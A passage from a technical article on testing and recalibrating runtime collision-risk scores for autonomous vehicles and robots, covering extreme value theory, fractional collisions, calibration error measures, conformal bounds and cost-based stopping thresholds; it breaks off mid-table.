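If the shape is zero, this becomes exp(−y / scale). The analyst estimates the scale and shape from the near misses and extends the curve to the point of collision. The analyst then multiplies the share beyond that point by the number of encounters above the threshold to get the expected number of collisions.

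Say that a car drives 250,000 km and 200 encounters exceed a threat number of 0.5, by an average of 0.08. A collision then corresponds to an excess of 0.5, more than six times the average. Three curves with that same average give very different answers:

| Shape | Scale | Share beyond the collision point | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.088 | 0.02% | 5.5 million km |
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.19% | 650,000 km |
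| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.51% | 240,000 km |

With 200 encounters, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.07, too large to reliably distinguish these curves, even though their estimated collision rates differ by a factor of 23. Lowering the threshold would supply more encounters, but it would also include routine braking, which may be of little use for estimating crash rates.

In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) tried the method on a 250,000 km field test and found the estimates "reasonable" compared with a rate of rear-end collisions derived from crash statistics. This is encouraging, but the test was too short to check the estimates against its own collisions. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, and at that rate a car would average fewer than one such crash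 over the test distance. An extrapolation with a wide margin of error can also agree with a reference figure fairly easily.

The reference figure may be wrong. Waymo cites an official estimate that 60% of US crashes involving only property damage go unreported to the police. It also warns against comparing crash rates with crashed-vehicle rates. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A score that predicts whether a particular car will crash corresponds to the crashed-vehicle rate.

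Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the choice of threat measure also had a significant effect on the conclusions. In an earlier paper, *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that measuring closeness to a state in which a collision is inevitable gave more robust results than measuring closeness to the collision itself. The two differ because a car 5 metres from a wall can avoid hitting it at walking pace but not at motorway speed.

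Whichever threat measure is used, this method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. If a car usually brakes late but in time, its near misses may predict its rear-end crashes well. But a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have no unusual near misses before it hits one, and its own sensor log might not show any it did have. Testing a runtime score with this method can also mislead if the score and the threat measure both depend on the distance and speed of the car ahead, because they will then tend to agree whether or not either predicts crashes.

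### Fractional collisions

Roy-Singh and colleagues' method gives each dangerous scene a probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no outcome. It identifies which road user started the conflict and when the other could first have reacted. It then simulates the second road user's response with many reaction times and braking strengths, and weights each result by how common that response is among people. In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car. The car injures the cyclist in 20% of the weighted simulations, causes only property damage in 30% and avoids a collision in 50%, so the scene counts as half a collision.

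Adding up these fractions should give the number of collisions to expect from a representative set of conflicts. Roy-Singh and colleagues began with more than 300 reconstructed scenes and report a total within 1% of the actual number. That figure applies only to the 82 SHRP2 scenes:

| Scenes | Number | Actual collisions | Fractional collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, collision | 17 | 17 | 12.6 |
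| SHRP2, near-collision | 65 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Dashcam, collision | 131 | 131 | 72.3 |
| Dashcam, near-collision | 37 | 0 | 6.4 |

The estimated risks added up to 17.15 for SHRP2, where there were 17 actual collisions, and to 78.7 for the dashcam scenes, where there were 131. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute the dashcam shortfall partly to the mix of scenes, which contained far too many collisions. This explanation is fair, because a method that allows for other possible reactions should give most collision scenes a risk below 1.

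The same argument weakens the 1% result, because the SHRP2 total also depends on how many collisions and near-collisions the researchers selected. The method gave collision scenes an average of 0.74 and near-collisions 0.07, so the total would match the 17 observed collisions if the sample included about 63 near-collisions. The researchers had selected 65, aiming for a representative range of driver responses. But the database contained about 15 near-collisions for every collision. At that ratio there would be 256 near-collisions, and if they scored like the selected ones, the total would be about 31, or 80% too high. The true discrepancy could be smaller, because the unselected near-collisions may have been milder.

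The comparison shows that modelling human reactions helps. A simpler model in which nobody reacted predicted 34 collisions in the same 82 scenes. In 91% of the scenes, the severity that the method rated most likely was the one that occurred. Its predicted totals by severity were less accurate. It predicted 2.1 crashes in the most severe class, where there were none, and 3.2 in the mildest, where there were seven.

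Before using the fractions to check a runtime score, an evaluator needs to know whether about 30% of the scenes with a value of 0.3 end in a collision. The comparison does not test this. If the fractions are accurate, they are less noisy than individual outcomes, because a scene that avoided a collision by luck no longer counts as zero. But if the score and the fractions rely on the same assumed reaction times, they can agree and both be wrong.

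Counting conflicts as fractions of a collision doesn't remove the need for many dangerous scenes, either. Roy-Singh and colleagues also reran their driving software on 250,000 miles of recorded sensor data. The software started six conflicts with other vehicles that carried some risk, and their probabilities added up to 0.4 injury-causing collisions and 1.7 with property damage. Even if all six sets of probabilities were exact, a total based on six conflicts would have a relative error of at least 41%. In six further conflicts, with cyclists, the model seemed to overestimate the risk of injury because it did not allow for swerving.

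### Fleet averages and high scores

Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system poses to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene. Road crash rates measure macroscopic risk, while a runtime score estimates microscopic risk.

A score can match the fleet average and still contain large errors. The following invented score correctly predicts Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the 271.3 million miles driven:

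| Score | Share of miles | Predicted rate (per million miles) | Predicted crashes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.4 | 107 | 19% |
| Raised | 0.9% | 20 | 49 | 28% |
| High | 0.1% | 94 | 26 | 39% |

If the high scores were twice the true rate and the others were correct, the fleet would have about 169 crashes instead of the expected 182. O/E would be 0.93, well within the 15% margin for the whole fleet. The error would probably show up among the high scores, with about 13 crashes instead of 26, but only after the fleet had driven more than 250 million miles. Splitting the high scores further, for instance by darkness or rain, would leave only a few crashes in each group.

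Even these high scores are far below the rates at which ReSonAte seemed to fail. If all of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes had happened while the true rate was one per minute, the cars would have spent only about three hours in those conditions since the service began. A competent fleet therefore has almost no driving at that level of danger to test a score against.

High scores are hard to check on the road because a car that trusts them will slow down or stop within seconds, so the data then show the risk after a response. If the car kept driving, a gross overestimate would soon become clear. For example, if a score predicts one collision per minute, three minutes of driving without a collision would have only a 5% chance if the score were right. But ignoring the warning for that long would be reckless if the score were correct. Evaluators therefore have to test high scores mainly in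 simulation or on closed tracks with dummy pedestrians, and low scores on the road, where cars drive far more miles. They can link the two using scores in the middle of the range, where simulated and real collisions are both common enough to compare.

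## Recalibrating learned safety predictors

Once there are enough outcomes to show that an estimator's scores are wrong, an engineer can often correct them without rebuilding the estimator. Recalibration does this by fitting a mapping from each raw score to a value closer to the observed frequency. Neural networks that predict safety from camera images usually need it, because their scores look like probabilities but often don't match the actual failure rate.

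### From a network's score to a probability

A network that classifies situations as "safe" or "unsafe" first computes one number for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, so 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but softmax does not ensure that they are calibrated.

Training pulls the scores towards the true frequencies, but two things commonly interfere. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and become overconfident about new ones. Developers also often train the network on a higher proportion of unsafe examples than occurs in practice, so that it doesn't learn to predict "safe" every time. Suppose 10% of situations end badly and the developers repeat those examples until they make up half of the training data. The network then learns odds that are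 nine times too high, and gives a risk score of 0.5 to a situation with a 10% risk.

### Fitting and testing the correction

To recalibrate the score, an engineer runs the trained network on situations that were not in its training data and records whether a collision occurs in each. The simplest method, binning, divides the scores into ranges and replaces every score in a range with the collision frequency observed there. Isotonic regression instead derives the ranges from the data, while ensuring that a higher raw score never receives a lower corrected value. It starts with the observed frequencies in order of raw score. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and uses their average, repeating this until no decreases remain.

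In this invented example, the engineer has 100 fitting runs and 100 test runs at each raw risk score:

| Raw score | Fitting runs with a collision | Recalibrated score | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.10 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0.30 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 0.42 | 45 |

The collision frequency falls from 12% to 8% between the second and third rows, so isotonic regression merges the two groups, which together had 20 collisions in 200 runs, and gives both a corrected score of 0.10. The other groups keep their own frequencies. The corrected scores match the collision frequencies in the fitting runs by construction, so the engineer needs the separate test runs to check them.

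Other methods assume a shape for the correction and need less data. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds of the raw score by one constant and adds another. Temperature scaling only divides the log odds by a constant, so it can make scores more or less extreme but always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It therefore could not correct the error caused by repeating unsafe examples, where a score of 0.5 should become 0.1.

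### Expected, maximum and conservative error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the remaining error in one number. To compute it, the evaluator groups cases with similar predictions, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest difference. In the test runs above, recalibration lowers the ECE from 0.30 to 0.02 and the MCE from 0.45 to 0.03.

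Both measures treat a false sense of safety and an unnecessary warning alike. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore introduced conservative calibration error (CCE), which counts only excess confidence in safety:

CCE = largest value of (predicted probability of safety − observed frequency of safety).

A CCE of zero or less means that the system is at least as safe as predicted at every level of the score. The raw scores in the example have a CCE of −0.04, because they overestimate the risk everywhere. Recalibration made the scores far more accurate but removed this safety margin. The CCE rose to +0.03, because 45% of the test runs in the last row had a collision and the corrected score was 0.42.

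The ECE can also hide large errors in rare high scores. If 99.9% of predictions are exactly right and the other 0.1% are wrong by 0.5, the ECE is only 0.0005. The MCE and CCE would reveal this error if the high scores had their own group, but each depends on a single group and is unreliable when that group contains few cases.

### Combining the confidence of several monitors

Ruchkin and colleagues use these measures for systems that engineers have proved safe under certain assumptions. The proof no longer applies once an assumption fails, so their framework estimates during operation whether the assumptions still hold. Engineers build a monitor for each assumption, recalibrate its output with Platt scaling, and combine the results into one confidence value. If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the natural way to combine their confidences is to multiply them.

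Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the product's error. Let e₁ and e₂ be the MCEs of the two monitors, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of their outputs. Unless the errors are very large,

ECE of the product ≤ s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

The proof requires the two assumptions to be independent among cases with the same combined confidence. The combined value must also add no information about either assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor already captures, and knowing the combined value must not make either monitor's output more variable. A further theorem extends the limit from the assumptions to safety by adding one term for safe behaviour that the mathematical model leaves out and another for cases where the system stays safe although an assumption has failed.

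Dependence does less harm here than it does with barriers, because safety requires both assumptions to hold. If each holds with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81. The true probability is 0.90 if the two always fail together and 0.80 if they never do, so the product can be too low by up to 0.09 but too high by at most 0.01. It can be too high by more when confidence is lower. If each holds with probability 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true probability could be zero.

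The two case studies were a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps, and a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In both, one monitor checked whether the vehicle's state was in the region covered by the proof, and the other whether its motion matched the model. The car's hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed, and the underwater vehicle had a 33% chance of a stuck fin. There were 2,002 runs of the car but only 194 of the underwater vehicle. These are the results for predicting safety:

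| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUROC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Motion only | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |

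The product ranked dangerous cases better than either monitor alone and was less overconfident. Logistic regression was slightly better calibrated, but it requires recordings of both monitors together, while the product lets separate teams develop and test each monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian combination, which they compare to ReSonAte's method. The Bayesian combination had the best AUROC for the underwater vehicle, 0.917, but the worst ECE for the car, 0.328.

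The proved limits are much weaker than these results. The car's two monitors had MCEs of 0.157 and 0.322 for their own assumptions, so the formula gives a limit above 0.5 for the product. The measured ECE for both assumptions together was 0.087. The one-sided guarantee is also weak, since even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, a product of 0.5 guarantees only a 25% chance that both assumptions hold.

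An engineer can add a safety margin by penalising overconfidence more heavily when fitting the correction. Ruchkin and colleagues tried a penalty four times as large as the one for underconfidence, which would turn a true probability of 0.9 into an estimate of about 0.69. For the underwater vehicle, the product's CCE fell from 0.184 to −0.080, but its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, the ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.223 and the CCE barely changed, because the motion monitor became more conservative on average but less so when its confidence was above 90%. An engineer therefore has to check the margin at each level of confidence.

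Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, build the margin into the model instead. Before operation, their method divides all possible states into small boxes and computes the lowest probability of staying safe from each box. During operation, the vehicle looks up the value for its estimated state. They prove that this value never overstates safety if the model is conservative and the state estimates are calibrated. The second condition did not hold for the robot in the crowd experiment.

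### Predicting safety from images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, recalibrated neural networks that predicted safety using only a system's recent camera images and control commands, with no model of the system. They tested a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of vertical, and a small physical Donkey Car that had to stay in its lane. The networks predicted whether each system would be safe a fixed number of frames later, so a car that left the track and returned before that frame would count as safe.

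The researchers balanced safe and unsafe examples in training, so the raw scores had the problem described above. They tried seven recalibration methods on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest ECE, which was isotonic regression for the racing car and a related method that averages several nearly isotonic fits for the other two. They then measured the error on separate test data. The results for their simplest image network were:

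| System | Frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 0.135 | 0.003 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

Recalibration helped the physical car least. For one of the other networks, it lowered the ECE at 90 frames only from 0.271 to 0.235. A likely reason is that the Donkey Car had less data. Its images had to be labelled by hand, and people labelled a little over 10,000, while the racing car had 60,000 samples for recalibration alone.

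A predictor can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. Some of the networks first forecast a compressed version of the future image and then classify it as safe or unsafe. After recalibration, one of these had an ECE of 0.0007 for the racing car at 180 frames, but its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for predicting 50% every time. Another had an ECE of 0.0002 and a Brier score of 0.05, so it was about equally well calibrated and far more informative.

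Some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other, however. The Brier score of a set of predictions is never lower than the square of its ECE. For the cart and pole at 30 frames, an ECE of 0.739 implies a Brier score of at least 0.55, but Mao and colleagues report 0.19. Several other pairs of scores conflict in the same way, including some after recalibration. Either the two scores come from different predictions, or one of them contains a mistake. Recalibration improves the scores for nearly all the networks, but the reported sizes of the improvements may be unreliable.

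### What the conformal bound guarantees

Mao and colleagues also attach a margin of error to each corrected prediction. They use conformal prediction, a family of methods that set limits from the ranked errors on past data. They sort the validation cases by predicted safety and divide them into equal-sized groups. They then draw many random samples, with replacement, from one group and compute, for each sample, the difference between the average prediction and the share of cases that turned out safe. With 1,000 samples and a 95% level, the margin is the 951st smallest difference.

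If someone draws one more sample of the same size from the same group, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 95% that the sample's average error will stay within the margin. This guarantee covers an average over many cases like those in the validation data, so it would help an operator estimate how many of the next thousand similar situations will end safely. It does not bound the error of a vehicle's current prediction.

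Suppose the average predicted safety in a group of situations is 0.90. The true probability of safety is 0.99 in half of them and 0.81 in the other half, perhaps because a wet road is hard to see in the images, so the group's average prediction is exactly right. The average margin for the cart and pole is 0.04, which would give a stated interval of 0.86 to 0.94. That interval contains neither 0.99 nor 0.81. Mao and colleagues write that the interval contains the true probability of safety in 95% of cases, but their theorem does not prove this.

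The samples also come from a fixed set of validation cases, so the theorem does not cover the chance that those cases were unusual. The researchers tested the margins on separate data and found that they contained the error 96% of the time for the racing car and the cart, and 99% for the Donkey Car. The average margins were 0.09 for the racing car and 0.06 for the Donkey Car. These would be useful for a prediction near 0.5, but a margin of 0.09 is too wide to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk, which a vehicle often needs to do.

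### Weather, new software and long horizons

A recalibration mapping records how often collisions followed each score in one set of conditions. Suppose an engineer fits the mapping from the earlier example in dry weather, where a raw score of 0.7 meant a 30% risk. If fog hides some of the pedestrians, the same raw score may precede a collision 60% of the time, but the mapping still returns 0.30. The conformal margin does not grow either, although Mao and colleagues expect unfamiliar situations to produce wider intervals. In their algorithm, the width depends only on the group into which the prediction falls, so a confidently wrong prediction receives the same margin as other confident predictions.

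New software can also invalidate the mapping. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained a failure monitor for robot arms on one control program and applied it unchanged to another. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On a program called OpenVLA, the transferred monitor scored 0.68, compared with 0.77 for a monitor trained on OpenVLA. In the other direction, the transferred monitor scored 0.82, compared with 0.87. These figures measure the accuracy of alarms, not probabilities, but a change that moves scores across an alarm threshold will usually worsen their calibration too.

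Forecasting over long horizons causes a similar shift, even when nothing outside the vehicle changes. Small errors in an image-forecasting network's output carry into its later forecasts, so the safety check receives blurred or distorted images unlike those it was trained on. In Mao and colleagues' racing simulation, the check wrongly passed 0.4% of unsafe images under normal conditions and 53% in a set of 500 badly distorted forecasts.

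Their remedy adapts the safety check to each new image without needing to know the outcome. The program makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the predictions for them. It then adjusts the network slightly so that this average moves closer to 0 or 1. These are the shares of unsafe images that the check wrongly passed:

| System | Normal images, original | Normal images, adapted | Distorted forecasts, original | Distorted forecasts, adapted |
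|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 0.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 1.3% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | 2.7% | 3.2% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The adaptation clearly helps with distorted images, but Mao and colleagues do not report calibration error after it, and there is reason to expect that it makes calibration worse. If a scene has a 60% chance of being safe and the network correctly outputs 0.6, the adaptation still pushes the score towards 1. Any recalibration fitted to the original scores then no longer applies. An engineer who uses this method should fit the recalibration to the adapted scores and test it again under the new conditions.

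### Monitors judged by their alarms

Many recent monitors have no published calibration results. One example is a variant of RiskMonitor, from *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that also uses the predicted positions of other road users relative to the car's planned path. On recorded drives, its AUROC was about 0.90 for each of four driving programs. With one false alarm every two minutes, it detected 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes. In a simulator of dangerous scenes, braking when it raised an alarm lowered one program's collision rate from 64% to 24%. These results support using it as an alarm, but the paper reports neither ECE nor a plot of predicted against observed frequencies.

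The raw scores are probably far too high because of how the monitor's networks are trained. About 8% of the recorded frames count as collisions. Each network trains on all of these but only a quarter of the other frames, and the training formula gives a collision frame three times the weight of a safe one. Together these multiply the predicted odds of a collision by about 12, so a frame with an 8% risk should receive a score near 0.5. Temperature scaling, the researchers' suggested next step, could not correct this error, but Platt scaling or isotonic regression could. Even then, the score would not be the probability of a crash, because any plan that comes within one metre of another road user's recorded position is labelled a collision.

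Liu and colleagues use "calibration" to mean setting ReAP's alarm thresholds from successful runs. Their monitor computes one score from the current image and another from the predicted result of the robot's next actions, and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. With each threshold meant to allow false alarms in 15% of successful runs, the combined monitor raised them in 21 of 75 successful runs (28%) with OpenVLA and in 3 of 90 (3%) with another control program. Most of the excess with OpenVLA comes from combining the two scores, since each alone gave false alarms in 17% to 19% of runs.

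ReAP's scores are not probabilities, even in principle. In training, every moment of a successful run has a target of 0, while the target in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The ideal score is therefore about 0.5 both halfway through a run that is certain to fail and near the end of a run that has an even chance of failing. This training produced earlier alarms than labelling every moment of a failed run with 1. Liu and colleagues measure how early and how accurately the monitor warns, but they do not report calibration error. To turn the scores into probabilities, an engineer would have to fit a mapping from scores to observed failures, probably a different one for each stage of a run.

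### Shared scores and missing data

Isotonic regression can correct a calibration curve of almost any shape, provided that higher scores correspond to higher risk. But it always gives situations with the same raw score the same corrected score. For example, a simple rule tested alongside RiskMonitor gives a score of zero whenever no predicted road user overlaps the planned path. Between 39% and 55% of the collision frames scored zero, as did most of the safe frames. Recalibration could replace the zero with the average risk of these frames, roughly 3% to 5%, but it could not separate the dangerous frames from the safe ones.

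At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of safe frames, RiskMonitor's newer variant caught 79% of collisions with objects that one driving program had detected, but only 18% of collisions with objects the program had missed. If the missed objects leave no trace in the monitor's inputs, no mapping of its output can recover them, and only better information will help. Where the missing information is available at runtime, such as whether a camera is blocked, an engineer can add it to the network's inputs or fit a separate mapping for each condition, using outcomes observed under that condition.

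High scores are the hardest to correct because they often have no usable outcomes. Suppose the car in the isotonic example always brakes at a raw score of 0.8 or more, so the fitting data for driving on without braking end at 0.7. Isotonic regression normally gives every higher score the last fitted value, here 0.30. A raw score of 0.9 would then become 0.30, although the test runs without braking at that score had collisions 45% of the time. A score of 0.99 would also become 0.30, so the corrected scores would no longer distinguish a risky situation from an extreme one.

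A method with a fixed shape avoids this plateau by extending its curve beyond the data, but the extension may be wrong. In ReSonAte, the line fitted only to runs with predictions up to 1.0 collision per minute would recalibrate a prediction of 2.0 to about 1.86, while the line fitted to all the runs gives 1.32.

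## Evidence to require before a risk score controls decisions

An evaluator should know which decisions a risk score will control before choosing what to test. The importance of the score's errors depends on whether they change what the vehicle does and how serious the consequences are. A score that is nearly right on average can still lead to bad decisions, while large errors in some conditions may not change any decision.

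### When stopping is worthwhile

Suppose a vehicle can either continue or stop for the next minute. Let r be the expected number of collisions in that minute if it continues, S the cost of a stop, C the cost of a collision, and e the share of collisions that stopping prevents. Continuing costs r × C on average, while stopping costs S + (1 − e) × r × C. Stopping is cheaper when

r > S / (e × C).

Take a warehouse robot that sometimes bumps into shelves. If a collision costs 2.5 times as much as a one-minute stop, and stopping prevents 80% of collisions, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 2.5), or 0.5 collisions per minute. Here are four possible errors, with the cost of the resulting decision in multiples of the cost of a stop:

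| Reported rate | True rate | Robot's action | Better action | Extra cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.3 | Stop | Stop | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Continue | Stop | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Stop | Continue | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Continue | Stop | 2.0 |

If a risk score reports a collision rate of 2.0 when the true rate is 1.3, the error doesn't affect the decision, because the robot should stop at either rate. But if it reports 0.3 when the true rate is 0.6, the robot keeps moving when it should stop. The added loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between the true rate and the stopping threshold. An evaluator therefore has to check scores close to the threshold, where small errors can change decisions, and also look for conditions in which the score is low but the true rate is very high.

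For a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 collisions per minute, ReSonAte's overestimation above one collision per minute would be harmless, but its underestimation at low rates would make the vehicle stop slightly too late. Both of its fitted lines reach an observed rate of 0.5 at a predicted rate of about 0.4. With a threshold of 1.5, the vehicle would instead stop needlessly at predictions between 1.5 and about 2.3, where the line fitted to all runs is still below an observed rate of 1.5.

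Thresholds for road vehicles are far lower. If a stop costs $2 in delay, a collision costs $50,000 and stopping prevents 80% of collisions, the threshold is 2 / 40,000, or 1 in 20,000. But stopping in traffic can also cause collisions. If one stop in 10,000 causes an equally expensive rear-end collision, that adds $5 to the average cost of a stop, more than the delay does, and raises the threshold to about 1 in 5,700.

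The share of collisions that stopping prevents needs separate evidence, because the threshold doubles if the true share is 40% instead of 80%. The share also depends on the situation, since stopping may prevent nearly all collisions with a pedestrian ahead but none with a lorry approaching from behind.

### Missed interventions and needless stops

In the road example, a needless stop wastes at most $7, while a missed stop can cost almost $40,000. This difference justifies a low threshold, but the formula already accounts for it, so adding a margin to the score "to be safe" counts it twice. Needless stops can also be numerous, and a million of them a year could cost $7 million, as much as stopping saves in about 175 collisions.

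ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without a fault in the driving system, treats unintended braking as hazardous because another vehicle may run into the car or a passenger may fall. In the standard's example for automatic emergency braking, as described by Betschinske and colleagues, the system must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. An engineer estimates the average distance between those collisions by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of collisions. This criterion is strict because most unnecessary braking does not cause a crash. If one unnecessary braking event in 20 did, the criterion would be 20 times stricter than a direct comparison of collisions. It is also lenient in one respect, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause.

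Letting a stopped vehicle move again is a separate decision, and random error in the score can trigger it while the danger is unchanged. Suppose the true rate is 0.6 collisions per minute, the threshold is 0.5, and each reading of the score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single reading falls below 0.5 about 16% of the time. If the vehicle takes up to ten independent readings and moves off after the first one below 0.5, it has an 82% chance of moving off. The readings on which it moves off are disproportionately underestimates, even if the score is right on average. Engineers can require a lower score for moving off than for stopping, or require the score to stay low for some time. The evaluator should then compare the score with outcomes specifically after the vehicle is allowed to move again.

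### Uses that need only a ranking

An engineer who has time to review only 100 of 10,000 recordings can choose them by the order of their risk scores. The 100 highest-scoring recordings are the same whether the scores are correct or all ten times too high. Order is also enough for a warning light with a tuned threshold, or for choosing the safest of several equally quick paths.

Absolute values matter when the vehicle has to weigh risk against something else. The choice between a direct route and a five-minute detour depends on whether the detour avoids a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-100,000 risk. Absolute values also matter for any controller with a threshold derived from costs, and for an operator who adds up predicted collisions to decide whether a fleet can start service in a new city.

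The required evidence also depends on whether the score can only make the car more cautious or can also make it less cautious. Suppose engineers have shown, without using the score, that a car is acceptably safe below a fixed speed. If the score can only lower the speed further, an underestimate loses a possible safety benefit but leaves the car as safe as it would be without the score. If a low score lets the car exceed the fixed speed, an underestimate can cause collisions that would not otherwise happen. The second use needs much stronger evidence about low scores, for which collision data are hardest to collect.

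### What the evaluator should ask for

A score that will slow, stop or release a vehicle should come with the following evidence:

| Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|
| Written definitions of the outcome, the exposure and the vehicle's response policy, dated before the runs | A team that chooses definitions after seeing the results can make almost any score look right |
| A frozen estimator, including its smoothing and any recalibration | If the software changes midway, the result describes neither version |
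| Test scenes that played no part in fitting | A score usually fits its own development scenes better than new ones |
| O/E, intercept, slope and a calibration curve, all with intervals that allow for repeated scenes | Each of these can look right while another reveals an error |
| Separate results near the decision threshold | Errors there change what the vehicle does |
| Separate results for a few operating conditions, chosen in advance | Underestimation in fog can cancel overestimation in clear air |
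| A comparison with a constant rate | If the constant predicts equally well, a fixed speed limit may do the same job |
| A declared range, above which the controller treats every score only as "high" | Without outcomes at those scores, the exact number has no support |
| Monitoring after release, and a fallback that does not need the score | Software, sensors, roads and traffic change |

The response policy belongs in the first row because it determines which risk the score should match.

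The declared range does little harm if the threshold lies well inside it. A vehicle that stops at 0.5 should stop whether the true rate is 1.3 or 2.0. However, it can't compare two dangerous options. If stopping on a motorway and continuing to the next exit both score "high", engineers have to decide in advance what the vehicle should do.

The range needs a lower limit too. If runs with very low scores total an hour of driving with no collisions, the upper 95% bound on their collision rate is about 0.05 per minute. A score of 0.001 is fifty times lower than the test could establish, so a controller should not rely on it. This matters especially when low scores allow a vehicle to drive faster.

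Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. For smaller samples, they accept checking only the calibration intercept and slope. A developer with 30 collisions can follow this advice, but should then propose a use that is acceptable without a precise curve, such as warning a human driver.

### A worked acceptance rule

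An illustrative acceptance rule, not an official standard, could require the upper 95% bound of O/E to be below 1.25 near the decision threshold. If the vehicle stops at a predicted rate of 0.5 collisions per minute, "near" might mean predicted rates from 0.4 to 0.6.

The cost formula gives the limit of 1.25 a simple meaning. If the true rate is 25% above a score that sits just under the threshold, the vehicle continues when it should stop, and the extra cost is

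e × C × 0.25 × S / (e × C) = 0.25 × S,

a quarter of the cost of a stop. This holds whatever a collision costs, because a higher cost also lowers the threshold.

The number of collisions needed follows from the width of the interval. For n observed collisions, the upper bound is roughly O/E × exp(1.96 / √n). With an O/E of exactly 1, the bound is below 1.25 when

n > (1.96 / ln 1.25)² = 77.2,

or 78 collisions. A perfectly calibrated score would pass only about half the time with this many, because chance pushes the observed count above the prediction about as often as below it. An 80% chance of passing takes about 160 expected collisions, and a 90% chance about 200. These figures use the upper end of the usual two-sided interval. A one-sided 95% bound would lower the figure for an even chance to about 55, so the rule has to state which bound it means.

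In the first invented data set used to illustrate Poisson regression, the runs with a predicted rate of 0.6 had 58 collisions against a predicted 60. The upper bound is 1.2497, so the score just passes and would fail with one more collision. The second invented data set had an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 but more collisions than predicted at low predicted rates. Its score would pass easily at a threshold of 0.6, with a bound of 1.02, but fail badly at 0.2, with a bound of 2.4.

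On its published results, ReSonAte would fail this requirement for a threshold near 0.4. Its predictions for its two mildest scenes were 0.36 and 0.38, which amount to about 15 collisions in total, and about 18 occurred. The ratio of observed to expected collisions (O/E) is about 1.2, with an upper bound of about 1.9. That is too few collisions to show that the score is dangerous, but this kind of rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to collect more data.

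The rule does not prevent needless stops. A score that was always ten times too high would have an O/E of 0.1 and pass with very few collisions. A second limit could, for example, require the lower bound to exceed 0.5. Repeated scenes that doubled the variance of the counts would double the number of collisions needed.

In the warehouse, observing 200 collisions at 0.5 per minute takes less than seven hours of simulated driving. At the road threshold, a 1 in 5,700 chance of collision per minute, observing even 78 collisions would take about 7,400 hours of driving, with the car ignoring its own warnings. The evidence would therefore have to come mainly from simulation.

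### Results by operating condition

An average can hide a serious weakness in one kind of weather, as Herd, Kelly and Trapp showed in *CUBICS* (August 2026). Their framework divides a vehicle's operating conditions into "situations", such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate reliability estimate for each. They tried it on a network that detects objects in road images, using about 10,000 images from a public data set. These are the results for detecting people:

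| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
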